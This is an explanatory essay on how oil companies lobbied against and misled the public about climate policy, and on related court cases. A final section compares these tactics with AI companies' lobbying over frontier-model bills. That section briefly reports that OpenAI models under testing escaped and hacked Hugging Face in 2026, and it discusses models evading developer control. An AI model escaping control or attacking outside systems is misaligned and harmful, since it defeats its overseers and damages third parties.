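If an oil refiner's shares fall by 0.5% more than expected when the odds of a law passing rise by 10 percentage points, certain passage would cost the refiner about 5% of its value. *Forecasting the Cost to Firms of Climate Policy using Prediction Markets* (Meng, 2014) had already used this method to estimate that the bill would reduce the total value of companies listed on US stock exchanges by about $150 billion, or 1%.

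Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying on the bill, about 14% of all US lobbying expenditure in 2009–10 (Meng, *Political lobbying and climate policy*). Much of that money came from companies that expected to benefit, such as General Electric. The expected losers included Marathon Oil, but also Ford, Boeing and Walmart (Gabbatiss 2019, *Lobbying against key US climate regulation 'cost society $60bn', study finds*). *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, from the University of Chicago's energy policy institute (EPIC), found that the expected winners spent more than the losers, but the losers' lobbying was more effective.

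Overall, lobbying reduced the bill's chance of passing from 55% to 42%, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Climate Undermined by Lobbying*. That is a fall of 13 percentage points, or nearly a quarter of the original chance. Even so, the bill would have had a 45% chance of failing without any lobbying. If lobbying never accidentally helped the bill, the probability that it was decisive, given that the bill did fail, is

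(58% − 45%) ÷ 58% ≈ 22%.

The bill would probably have failed anyway, by Meng and Rode's own figures. It also faced other obstacles. President Obama put health care first, the conservative Tea Party movement was growing, and after Senator Edward Kennedy died, the Democrats lost the 60-vote Senate majority they needed to overcome delaying tactics. Governments failed to agree on a binding treaty in Copenhagen in December 2009. Senate leaders dropped the bill in July 2010.

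The estimate also rests on a small betting market. Only 143 people traded the contracts, which were worth $190,000, and two traders accounted for 38% of the buying and 22% of the selling. Meng tested whether these two had distorted the results and found no sign of it. Meng also compared manufacturers in industries that used just enough energy to qualify for free emissions permits with those just below the threshold. The expected results of those that qualified were about 6% better, which suggests that investors understood the bill in some detail.

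A more serious uncertainty is why the losers' spending had more effect. If both sides had been equally effective, the winners' higher spending should have improved the bill's chances. The result depends on the difference in effectiveness, and Meng's 2014 paper had found no significant difference between winners and losers in the relationship between lobbying and stakes. Meng and Rode suggested to Gabbatiss that the losers may have been better organised or better informed, or may also have lobbied on related issues, but they didn't have the data to test these ideas.

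The 13 points also combine lobbying by every kind of company, for and against the bill, so they don't measure the fossil fuel industry's influence. They leave out advertising and payments to think tanks, and the 2014 paper also excluded trade associations, which would include the American Petroleum Institute. The 55% chance wasn't a neutral starting point either, because by 2009 senators and voters had heard twenty years of arguments that the science was unsettled and that limits on emissions would ruin the economy. If those arguments had made some senators unwilling to vote for any climate bill, the 55% was already lower as a result.

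Meng and Rode also found that Congress could have improved the bill's chances by giving more of the free permits to the companies that opposed it. Doing so would have been unpopular, but the finding suggests that some of the opposition was about money and open to bargaining.

### Emissions and the missing comparison

To measure the campaigns' effect on emissions, researchers would need to compare what happened with what would have happened without the campaigns. They can sometimes estimate this kind of effect by comparing two similar places, only one of which experienced a policy or a campaign. That is hard to do here because companies campaigned in many countries and sold fuel in a world market. The places with the most powerful oil companies also tend to have cheap fuel and many oil workers, both of which would encourage resistance to limits even without a campaign.

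Waxman–Markey shows that emissions can depend only weakly on whether a bill becomes law. Gabbatiss explains that Meng and Rode started from an earlier estimate that the emissions the bill would have prevented would do $467 billion of damage worldwide. They multiplied this by 13% to get a "social cost" of lobbying of about $60 billion. But US emissions in 2020 were about a fifth below their 2005 level, so the country met the bill's first target without the bill. Cheap gas had replaced much of its coal, and the pandemic had kept people at home. The $467 billion estimate depends on a forecast of what would happen without the law, which could be wrong in either direction. The bill's 2030 target, a cut of 42%, would have been much harder to reach by luck.

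Several other causes would have kept emissions high even if every company had been candid from the start:

- Fossil fuels were cheap. For most of the past forty years, coal was among the cheapest ways to supply electricity to a fast-growing economy such as China's.
- Clean technology often costs more at the start and saves money later. Suppose a heat pump costs $6,000 more than a gas boiler and saves $600 a year. A household that borrows the extra money at 3% pays $180 in interest in the first year and comes out ahead. At 10% the interest is $600, which wipes out the saving.
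- No treaty has fully solved the problem of free riding between countries.
- Many voters who accept the science don't want to pay much to act on it. Washington state's voters rejected carbon charges in both 2016 and 2018, and the oil industry campaigned heavily only against the second. The comparison isn't clean, because some environmental groups opposed the first.

Belief in climate change isn't enough to bring emissions down. In Spampatti and colleagues' survey of people in twelve countries, belief that climate change is real averaged 4 out of 5, yet world emissions are still close to their highest level. Belief may not always be necessary either. The panel's review includes a study that found people may take climate action without accepting that humans caused the warming.

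The panel can't say how much misinformation matters compared with these other causes. It searched for studies using terms such as "denial", "misinformation" and "obstruction", then kept mainly the most cited. That kind of search will find research on misleading messages, but not on the price of coal or the interest rates that poor countries pay.

The industry's share of the effect can't be found by subtracting the other causes, though, because the industry influenced some of those causes too. It campaigned against the Kyoto treaty, promoted high estimates of what emissions limits would cost voters, and lobbied against rules that would have made fossil fuels more expensive. Meng argues that the failure of Waxman–Markey also had effects abroad. Negotiators let countries choose their own pledges under the Paris Agreement partly so that the United States could join without a binding climate law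 at home.

If the campaigns only postponed the same cuts, the extra emissions are roughly

years of delay × emissions per year when the cuts should have begun.

At the 2026 rate, one year of delay adds about 43 billion tonnes of CO2. Nobody has a reliable figure for how many years the campaigns delayed climate policy. Estimates could range from close to zero, if voters and cheap coal would have blocked serious limits anyway, to ten years or more, if the United States would otherwise have joined the Kyoto Protocol and persuaded others to follow.

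## How can deception be told from honest disagreement?

Opposing a climate law or doubting a forecast isn't evidence of deception by itself, because companies are entitled to lobby and a sceptic who disputes the majority view may turn out to be right. Whether a campaign succeeded in delaying a law also doesn't show whether it was honest.

### Four tests

1. **A gap between private belief and public statement.** A member of the Global Climate Coalition that knew the coalition's own advisers had rejected the contrarians' theories, and still cited those theories, would fail the test. But a company has thousands of employees, and one scientist's memo doesn't prove what the people who approved an advertisement believed.
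2. **Hidden sponsorship.** An Exxon executive wanted the company to help think tanks without being "known for its help". Concealing a sponsor deceives people about who is behind a message, even if the message is true.
3. **Standards of proof applied to one side only.** In 2014 ExxonMobil called estimates of climate damage too speculative to use, but was confident that none of its reserves would ever be stranded. Most people are harder on evidence they dislike, often without noticing, so a double standard may be a sign of bias and not of dishonesty.
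4. **Claims kept after refutation.** Someone who has read a good rebuttal, and neither answers it nor drops the claim, may have stopped caring whether it is true. But rebuttals can be wrong too.

A private admission or a concealed payment is fairly direct evidence of deception. Applying a double standard or stubbornly repeating a claim is weaker evidence, because honest people do both.

### Three hard cases

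If an oil company had said in 1985 that scientists had not yet detected human-caused warming, the statement would have been true and would have passed all four tests. It would have failed the first test if the company had added that there was no reason to expect serious warming, because Exxon's scientists had told their managers to expect it. The date matters as much as the wording, because a company repeating the 1985 statement in 1997 would have needed to explain why the IPCC was wrong.

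Suppose a climatologist publishes doubts about climate models for ten years without any industry money, then accepts $50,000 from a coal company. The money can't have caused the earlier doubts, but it could affect which subjects the climatologist studies next or make it harder to admit a mistake. A climatologist who discloses the payment and keeps answering critics is behaving honestly, even if the doubts are wrong. But if the coal company's own scientists have told it that the climatologist is mistaken, and it pays to spread the claims anyway, it is using a sincere person to deceive the public.

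A financial stake alone is a poor guide to who is right. Paul Offit, a prominent defender of vaccine safety, has investments in the vaccine industry, and Rajendra Pachauri, a former chair of the IPCC, had investments in alternative energy. A rule that excluded everyone with a financial stake would exclude both men along with the oil industry's experts. Furman's *The Fight against Doubt* takes both examples from a 2018 book of the same name by the philosophers Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann.

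The last case is an advertisement that says: "We have tripled our investment in wind power. Gas emits half as much CO2 as coal. We aim for net zero at our own sites by 2050." Every sentence could be true of a company that spends 97% of its investment budget on oil and gas, plans to produce more of both, and leaves its customers' emissions out of its pledge. Most readers would conclude that the company was moving away from fossil fuels.

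Deception can be identified by asking what an ordinary reader would believe after reading a company's statement, and whether the company knew that belief was false. Checking each sentence for accuracy won't reveal it, because accurate statements can still mislead by leaving something out. Every advertisement omits something, so an omission is deceptive only if the missing fact is important enough to change the reader's conclusion. European consumer law takes a similar approach. In its judgment on TotalEnergies, the Paris Judicial Court (2025) noted that a company can mislead consumers "even if the information presented is factually correct".

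### The dispute over harmful dissent

Some philosophers have tried to identify bad dissent without having to know the dissenter's motives. Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, began with an offer of $10,000 that they say the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, made to scientists whose results contradicted an IPCC report. They found it hard to say exactly why the offer looks corrupt. Scientists often hope for a particular result. Many also want money or fame, which can help science by encouraging them to try different lines of research. Biddle and Leuschner thought dissent motivated only by money or politics would be harmful, but outsiders can rarely prove such a motive, and some climate sceptics are sincere.

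They looked instead at who suffers if the dissenter is wrong. The worse a mistake would be, the more evidence people should demand, so the safety of a drug requires stronger evidence than the soundness of a batch of belt buckles. Philosophers call the danger of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one "inductive risk".

Researchers can shift this risk through their choice of methods. Among studies of low doses of the chemical bisphenol A, 90% of government-funded studies linked it to harm, while no industry-funded studies did. Some of the industry-funded researchers used a strain of rat that is unusually insensitive to oestrogen, the hormone that bisphenol A resembles. This made them less likely to raise a false alarm but more likely to miss a real danger. It also broke toxicologists' accepted rules for choosing test animals.

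Biddle and Leuschner concluded that dissent is likely to hold back knowledge if it meets four conditions:

1. Wrongly rejecting the accepted view would probably have severe consequences.
2. The dissenting research breaks established scientific standards.
3. It protects producers from a false alarm by exposing the public to more danger.
4. The producers and the people in danger are mostly different people.

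Biddle and Leuschner's main example is the "hockey stick", a graph by Michael Mann and two colleagues that shows temperatures rising sharply in the twentieth century. In 2003 and 2005 Stephen McIntyre and Ross McKitrick, neither of them a climate scientist, published papers attacking it. According to Biddle and Leuschner, they first used an incorrect version of the data and then discarded a real warming pattern as noise. A senator cited the first paper against a 2003 climate bill. In 2005 a congressman demanded Mann's funding sources, computer code and research history, and responding took up a great deal of Mann's research time. Physicists, by contrast, can ignore bad arguments against Einstein because no powerful industry loses money if he was right.

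De Melo-Martín and Intemann doubt that any such criteria work, and Miller sets out their objections in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?* People who deny that HIV causes AIDS, or that childhood vaccines are safe, threaten drug companies' profits instead of protecting them, so the third condition misses some very harmful dissent. Biddle and Leuschner claimed only that dissent meeting all four conditions is harmful, so these cases don't refute their claim, but they make the test less useful.

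Scientists also disagree about whether someone has broken the standards, because one group may dismiss as noise a pattern that another considers meaningful. In the dispute over the hockey stick graph, for example, a panel of the US National Research Council agreed in 2006 with McIntyre and McKitrick that Mann's statistical method could distort the shape of the curve, but found that it made little difference to the result. Their criticism was partly right, though politicians used it to suggest far more than it showed.

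De Melo-Martín and Intemann also worry about legitimate critics. *Who's Afraid of Dissent?* calls it "misguided and dangerous" to target dissent as an obstacle to public policy. *Are there limits to scientists' obligations to seek and engage dissenters?* (Intemann and de Melo-Martín 2014) rejects two other proposed rules, that dissenters must respond to criticism and that they must share some standards with the scientists they oppose. Their 2018 book recommends building public trust in scientists instead. Furman recounts their example of Thabo Mbeki, the South African president who suspected mainstream AIDS researchers of racism and consulted dissenting scientists. About 330,000 people died avoidably. De Melo-Martín and Intemann think the dissenters would have mattered little if Mbeki had trusted the mainstream researchers.

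Miller tries to rescue the idea with different criteria. On this account, dissent is inappropriate if it comes from a politically illegitimate process, distributes risk unfairly, or uses standards of evidence that can't separate a real effect from chance or that rule out an unwelcome result. As an example of the third, an industry researcher found that almost all the ladybirds that ate a genetically modified corn were dead after eight days, then stopped recording the next experiment after seven days and declared the corn safe. The evidence criterion is clear enough to use. The other two are harder to apply because Miller leaves it to political debate to settle which processes are legitimate and which distributions of risk are fair, and companies and their critics disagree about both.

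The doubters have the better argument against deciding in advance whose objections scientists may ignore. Their argument is weaker against publishing a campaign's memos and funding records, which leaves dissenters free to speak. Biddle and Leuschner's four conditions also don't detect deception, since a completely sincere sceptic could meet them all.

### What New York failed to prove

Courts ask whether a company made a misleading statement to people whom a particular law protects. They don't have to decide whether dissent was good for science. In 2018 New York's attorney general sued ExxonMobil under the Martin Act, a state law against securities fraud. The state had to show that a statement was misleading and "material", meaning important to a reasonable investor. It didn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive or that any investor relied on what it said.

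The case concerned the "proxy cost" of carbon that ExxonMobil had described to shareholders in 2014. New York argued that the company told investors it used one figure while using another for its own decisions, according to E&E News' *N.Y. loses ’round one,’ but fight against Big Oil isn’t over*. The judge, Barry Ostrager, accepted ExxonMobil's explanation that the two figures had different purposes. The company used the proxy cost to forecast how climate policies would reduce demand for fuel, and the other figure to estimate what a particular project would pay in charges on its emissions.

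Suppose a project emits a million tons of CO2 a year and the local government charges $30 a ton on a fifth of them, so the project owes $6 million a year. Applying a proxy cost of $80 to every ton would give $80 million, far more than the project owes.

In December 2019 Ostrager ruled that New York had not proved any material misrepresentation. Anderson (2020), a lawyer for ExxonMobil, sent the decision to a federal appeals court with a letter about it. It describes several gaps in the state's evidence:

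- No investor testified to having been misled, although the state had said it would call some who would. By 2014 ExxonMobil had also disclosed that it used both figures, the Los Angeles Times (2019) reported.
- One of the state's experts put the higher cost into 27 of ExxonMobil's internal models. At least 19 of them were not used for investment decisions, and the projects still earned an average return of 12.7%.
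- Another expert looked for falls in ExxonMobil's share price when the supposed truth came out. Only one of three dates passed the usual statistical test, the day after news of a Californian investigation. Ostrager pointed out that such news can hurt a share price whether or not the company did anything wrong.

The state had also accused ExxonMobil of two kinds of fraud that require proof of intent and reliance, but withdrew those claims at the end of the trial. The state did not appeal.

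Anderson wrote that the verdict had "exonerated" ExxonMobil on every claim. That is true of New York's claims, which concerned what the company told investors between 2013 and 2016 about how it accounted for climate regulation. Ostrager called the lawsuit "a securities fraud case, not a climate change case", and the trial did not test whether ExxonMobil or Mobil had misled the public about climate science in earlier decades.

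### The state and city suits

Lawyers for the oil companies count 60 state and local governments that have sued energy companies over climate change since 2017, according to the Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group. Some, including Massachusetts, use consumer-protection laws, which forbid misleading statements to buyers. A state can generally win penalties under these laws without showing how much warming the statements caused.

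Other governments want companies to pay for climate damage, and these cases are harder to prove. The governments may have to show that the companies misled people, that this led to higher emissions, and that those emissions caused local damage. The link between deception and emissions is the weakest, because nobody has a credible estimate of how much the companies' campaigns added to emissions.

The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and the Canadian oil company Suncor for climate damage in 2018, under state laws on nuisance and trespass. In May 2025 Colorado's highest court ruled 5–2 that federal law did not block the case (Climate Litigation Database). The companies appealed to the US Supreme Court, which heard the case on 5 October 2026. *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* (Kusnetz, 2026) reports that the Court's ruling could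 decide the fate of more than two dozen similar claims.

The companies' main defence is that greenhouse gases cross borders, so only federal law can govern them. "Boulder, Colorado, cannot make energy policy for the entire country," Suncor wrote in its petition, as quoted by Courthouse News. The Trump administration supports the companies. Boulder's lawyer replied that the case is about deception, not emissions. Both descriptions are partly right, because Boulder accuses the companies of misleading people but wants compensation for damage that emissions caused.

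Drugmand (2026), in *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court*, reports that several justices doubted the broadest version of the companies' defence, that the structure of the Constitution alone bars suits like Boulder's. Elena Kagan asked what text or precedent supported it. Chief Justice John Roberts observed that people can often sue in their own state over harm that began elsewhere. Brett Kavanaugh was more sympathetic to the companies and cited earlier rulings that limited states' role in disputes over pollution from other states.

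The companies also rely on the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution. That argument has become more awkward since the Environmental Protection Agency repealed its endangerment finding. The justices spent little time on this point.

The justices seemed more concerned about whether they could decide the case yet, since the Colorado courts have not held a trial or given a final judgment. Boulder can continue its case in Colorado if the Supreme Court decides it lacks jurisdiction or splits 4–4. A tie is possible because Justice Samuel Alito, who owns shares in ConocoPhillips, another oil company, has withdrawn from the case. Neither outcome would settle the question for other states. Mondaq, a legal news site, expects a decision by mid-2027. If the companies win, the ruling would not necessarily end suits that seek only penalties for misleading advertising, but the companies would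 probably argue that it should.

### The Paris judgment

"Greenwashing" means making a company or product seem better for the environment than it is. In October 2025 a Paris court held TotalEnergies responsible for greenwashing its climate strategy. It was the first court to rule this way against a major oil and gas company, according to Columbia Law School's *Greenwashing on Trial* (2025). Greenpeace France and two other groups had sued over a publicity campaign that began in 2021, when the company changed its name from Total.

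The groups challenged 44 communications, and the court found three misleading, according to Jones Day's *Paris Judicial Court Dismisses Most of NGOs' Claims Against TotalEnergies* (2025). The law covers only statements directly connected with selling to consumers. Osborne Clarke's *Communication on carbon neutrality ambitions Challenges and risk* (2025) explains that the judges therefore distinguished the website where people sign up for gas and electricity from the company's corporate website and its social media posts about its name and strategy.

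TotalEnergies had told consumers about its "ambition" to be carbon neutral by 2050 and to be a major player in the energy transition. It argued in court that an ambition is a hope, not a commitment, and that no single definition of carbon neutrality binds private companies. The judges objected that it hadn't told consumers it was following its own scenario for reaching neutrality, or that it was still increasing its oil and gas production and investment, Argus Media reports. They dismissed the groups' claims about the company's promotion of natural gas and biofuels.

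The court ordered TotalEnergies to pay the three groups a total of €39,000, including legal costs, a trivial sum for a company of its size. TotalEnergies also had to remove the misleading claims and link to the ruling on its website for 180 days, or face penalties of up to €20,000 a day, according to Insurance Journal's *French Court Penalizes TotalEnergies for Deceptive Greenwashing Claims* (2025). The judges also took account of a 2024 EU directive that sets a stricter standard for such promises, requiring a detailed and realistic plan with measurable targets and regular checks by an independent expert.

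### Free speech, public knowledge and demand

American law protects lobbying and political argument, even when the speaker is self-interested or wrong, but not fraud or misleading product advertisements. Mobil's 1997 advertorial against rushing into a treaty at Kyoto was an argument about public policy, so a court would probably hesitate to punish it. ExxonMobil's advertisements for algae fuel are closer to ordinary marketing, although the company had no algae fuel to sell.

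In the letter he sent with the New York decision, Anderson argued that the state had pursued ExxonMobil because it disliked the company's views on climate policy. He pointed out that Ostrager had mentioned "politically motivated statements" by a former attorney general. The concern is reasonable, since ExxonMobil had to produce millions of pages of documents in a case it won. But an official's political motives don't show that a company's statements were accurate.

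Companies also argue that the public already knew about the risk. This defense works well against investors, who can read annual reports, and Ostrager judged ExxonMobil's statements against all the information available to investors. It works less well for a company that spent years telling newspaper readers that the science was unsettled.

The consumer-demand defence is that people would have bought the fuel anyway. TotalEnergies told the Paris court that households' choice between gas and electricity depends first on the equipment in their homes, and cited a survey in which price mattered most. The judges can't have found this decisive, because a claim breaks the law only if it is likely to affect what consumers buy. The defence is stronger against a demand for climate damages. Many drivers would have bought the same petrol even if oil companies had told them everything, because they had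 no other way to get to work.

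## Which of these tactics have AI companies and their allies used?

Critics of frontier AI companies want governments to approve the most capable models before release, make developers liable for harm, limit how fast capabilities grow, or pause the most advanced work. Each would be costly, since a company that waits or slows down may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause on training anything more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. No leading company agreed to pause. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes how the other three demands had reached Congress as bill text by December 2026.

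In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a letter to Senate leaders from a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Cause. The signatories wanted the government to set binding safety standards, require independent audits and leave states free to go further.

The "AI industry" that answers these demands is divided. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta develop frontier models. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups and in OpenAI. Trade groups represent technology companies in general. The table grades the evidence that any of them has used each tactic. "Documented" means public records or statements clearly show its use. "Partial" means the evidence covers only a few of them or has a plausible innocent explanation. The grades don't measure sincerity, because an honest company can also warn about costs or China.

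| Tactic | Evidence | Who |
|---|---|---|
| Disputing the risk | Partial | Some investors and a senior Meta scientist |
| Secretly paying for doubt about the risk | Absent | – |
| Demanding proof first | Partial | Some investors; Anthropic, in a legal form |
| Warning about cost and innovation | Documented | OpenAI, Google, Meta, investors, trade groups |
| "China will win" | Documented | OpenAI, investors; Anthropic, for a different purpose |
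| Voluntary commitments in place of law | Partial | OpenAI in 2025 |
| Supporting regulation but opposing particular bills | Documented | OpenAI most clearly |
| Funding political groups | Documented | Investors, executives, Meta and, on the other side, Anthropic |
| Pressure on critics | Partial | OpenAI; a political network that its president helps to fund |

### Doubt and demands for proof

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in a 2023 essay that the idea that AI might decide to kill humanity is a category error. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed the same fear as nonsense. Both men openly stated their own views, and LeCun is a pioneer of the field. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have themselves warned that AI could cause a catastrophe, which makes it hard for their companies to deny the danger.

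No known record shows an AI company secretly paying scientists to cast doubt on a danger that its own staff accepted. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the most damaging oil industry memos took decades to become public.

Andreessen also complained that people who feared AI offered no testable hypothesis. It is fair to ask any forecaster for one. But requiring one before regulating has the same effect as demanding certainty about warming did, because companies can keep building while everyone waits. The requirement is also harder to meet for AI, since the only conclusive test of whether a system could permanently escape human control is for one to do it.

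Anthropic asked for something milder in 2024, when it urged California's legislators not to let the state punish a company for an inadequate safety plan before any harm had occurred. It argued that AI safety is a young science, so officials who fixed the methods in advance might choose the wrong ones. It preferred to hold companies responsible for their plans if a disaster followed. This gives companies a reason to be careful only if they would be able to pay for the damage and someone would survive to sue them.

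### SB 1047 and the cost of safety rules

The bill, SB 1047 by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener in August 2024 that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. He thought the federal government should set such rules instead. Wiener replied that the bill applied to any company doing business in California, so companies couldn't avoid it by moving away. Google and Meta also objected. Meta, which released models that anyone could download and modify, worried about liability for what other people did with them.

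The start-up investor Y Combinator went further, publishing a letter warning that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. The bill's criminal penalty was for lying to the government under oath, and legislators later removed it. The warnings about small companies were also weak, because the bill covered only models that cost at least $100 million to train, which few start-ups can afford. If a safety plan and audit had cost $2 million, they would have added 2% to the cost of training the cheapest of these models. Meta's objection was better, because a developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have already copied.

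The companies didn't all agree about the bill. After legislators accepted many of Anthropic's amendments, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owned the rival company xAI, supported the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that it singled out models by their size and cost and ignored whether people used them in risky settings.

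### "China will win"

In February 2025 the White House asked for advice on AI policy. OpenAI answered in March that a large number of state laws could slow American companies and help China catch up. OpenAI asked the federal government to shield companies from those laws if they volunteered to work with the government on safety and security.

Anthropic cited the same rivalry in its submission that month, but it asked the government to test powerful models for national security dangers and tighten restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Nvidia, which designs most of those chips, opposes such restrictions, arguing that Chinese customers will buy from Chinese suppliers instead. In 2025 it mocked Anthropic's account of chip smuggling as a tall tale. In December 2026 members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about Nvidia chips diverted to China through a company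 called Megaspeed. He said he hadn't known about it, Hashim and colleagues report.

So the rivalry with China can be a reason for more regulation or for less. Opponents of climate treaties made a similar argument about other countries' emissions, but whether it works for AI depends on which danger a person has in mind. Suppose that American and Chinese developers each have a 10% chance of losing control of a system, and that the two chances are independent. The chance that at least one of them does is

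1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 19%.

If the Americans stop, the chance falls to 10%, so American restraint reduces this danger even if China carries on. The benefit disappears only if Chinese developers respond by taking so many more risks that their own chance rises to 19%. But American restraint increases the danger that a hostile government gets the most powerful AI first. Anyone who cites China as a reason not to regulate has to show that this second danger matters more.

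### Promises in place of law

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the White House to test their models before release. At a summit in Seoul the following year, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Each framework lists the dangerous abilities the company will test for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards it will adopt if a model has any of these abilities.

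AI companies have also rewritten their own safety frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself the option of relaxing its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, and would announce the adjustment. Anthropic had originally promised to pause training if it couldn't make a model safe enough. In February 2026 it replaced this with a narrower promise to delay if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Its executives argued that stopping would help nobody if competitors continued.

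They are right that a careful company that drops out leaves the field to careless ones. But if every company may match its least careful rival, that rival effectively sets the standard for all of them. The same reasoning strongly supports a law, because it would bind that rival too.

In 2025, California considered SB 53, another bill by Wiener. It was milder than SB 1047 and mainly required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a company as complying with state requirements if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. This request is the best evidence that a company offered promises in place of law. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while several trade groups opposed it. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025.

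New York and Illinois have since passed laws that also cover safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In this case voluntary commitments didn't prevent legislation, and legislators used them as a starting point.

The coalition that wrote to the Senate thinks voluntary transparency will keep falling short without binding standards. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, made a similar case in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). He welcomed the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies, but argued that only legislation could require all of them to accept monitors.

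### For regulation, against the bill

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI once openly advocated licensing for powerful models. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed it to a Senate committee in May 2023. OpenAI then opposed SB 1047, saying the rules should be federal. In May 2025 Altman told senators it would be disastrous to require government approval before a company could release a powerful model. Until that testimony, OpenAI's record matched a familiar delay argument, supporting rules in principle but opposing the ones on offer.

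OpenAI's position changed again in the summer of 2026, after models it was testing escaped and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August it asked California to toughen the law it had opposed (Constantin (2026), *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September it asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including independent assessment and "evaluation gates" that models would have to pass before release (Stanciuc (2026), *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, described OpenAI as the most supportive company in bipartisan Senate talks.

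Two things count against the sceptical view that OpenAI supports strict rules when they are unlikely to pass. It has asked for specific measures that would take it time and money to follow, which is more than ExxonMobil did when it endorsed "prudent measures" against warming. The accident also gave it a good reason to change its mind.

Some investors have the opposite suspicion, that large AI companies want regulation because it would burden smaller competitors. The bills Congress has considered mostly avoid this problem. For example, a June 2026 draft applied its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to ArcaMax.

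### The fight over state laws

The industry has been most united in demanding federal pre-emption, a national law that overrides state laws on the same subject. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of a budget bill. Amodei publicly opposed the ban because it would have removed state rules without replacing them with a federal standard. The Senate removed the ban from the bill by 99 votes to 1.

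Supporters of pre-emption argue that a company can't sensibly follow fifty different sets of rules. This is a reasonable worry about the future, but so far only three states have passed laws aimed at frontier models, and those laws overlap heavily. A company that publishes a framework and reports incidents in California has already done much of what New York and Illinois require. The argument will be stronger if more states pass laws that conflict.

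The White House spent months trying to override state AI laws and dismissing AI's national security risks. Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) dates the White House's change of attitude to April 2026, when Anthropic announced a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. By June, the administration was negotiating with Congress to pre-empt some state laws in return for supporting child safety legislation, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026).

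That month Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would have overridden state laws on developing AI models (FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). Industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed it (the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, 2026). Bullock, a lawyer who studies AI policy, thought it was the best federal framework yet proposed, but that overriding state laws made it worse than nothing.

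In July, Obernolte introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, which kept pre-emption and required independent audits of the largest developers. He said he wanted to give companies "clear rules of the road" and keep the United States ahead, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that OpenAI endorsed the bill and its outside safety reviews.

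### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, Politico published a leaked confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. The leak surprised many of Anthropic's allies because the company had long argued for tougher rules than its competitors wanted. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing over $1 billion in damage. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

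Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, sets out how blocking a model would work:

1. An outside evaluator examines the company and its models. Evaluators certify themselves, and the company may pay them.
2. If the Commerce Department wants to stop a model, it asks a federal court for an order and makes its own detailed case.
3. The court decides every question afresh, without deferring to the department or the evaluator.
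4. The court must consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, objected that the bill doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on the market. The American Petroleum Institute's economists similarly estimated the cost of a climate treaty without estimating the benefit. The omission matters less in the bill, because the department would have to describe the danger to get an order. The burden of proof is a larger obstacle, because the government might have only days to show that a disaster was imminent, and the company understands the technology far better than the government does.

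Bullock argued that if anyone can become an evaluator and companies choose whom to pay, evaluators will compete to offer cheap and undemanding audits. Supporters of outside audits hope competition will make them more rigorous. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes such audits, praised the FRONTIER Act in a statement published by Capitol Releases and called for a competitive market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes". Competition could have either effect. Evaluators have a reason to be strict if they lose their licence or pay damages after missing a danger, but Anthropic's draft did not include licences for evaluators.

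The draft would also have overridden the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, and stopped state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. It would not have let the Commerce Department write new standards as the technology changed. Hashim thinks its provisions on company security and on AI systems that do AI research are good, but that it might have made a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law.

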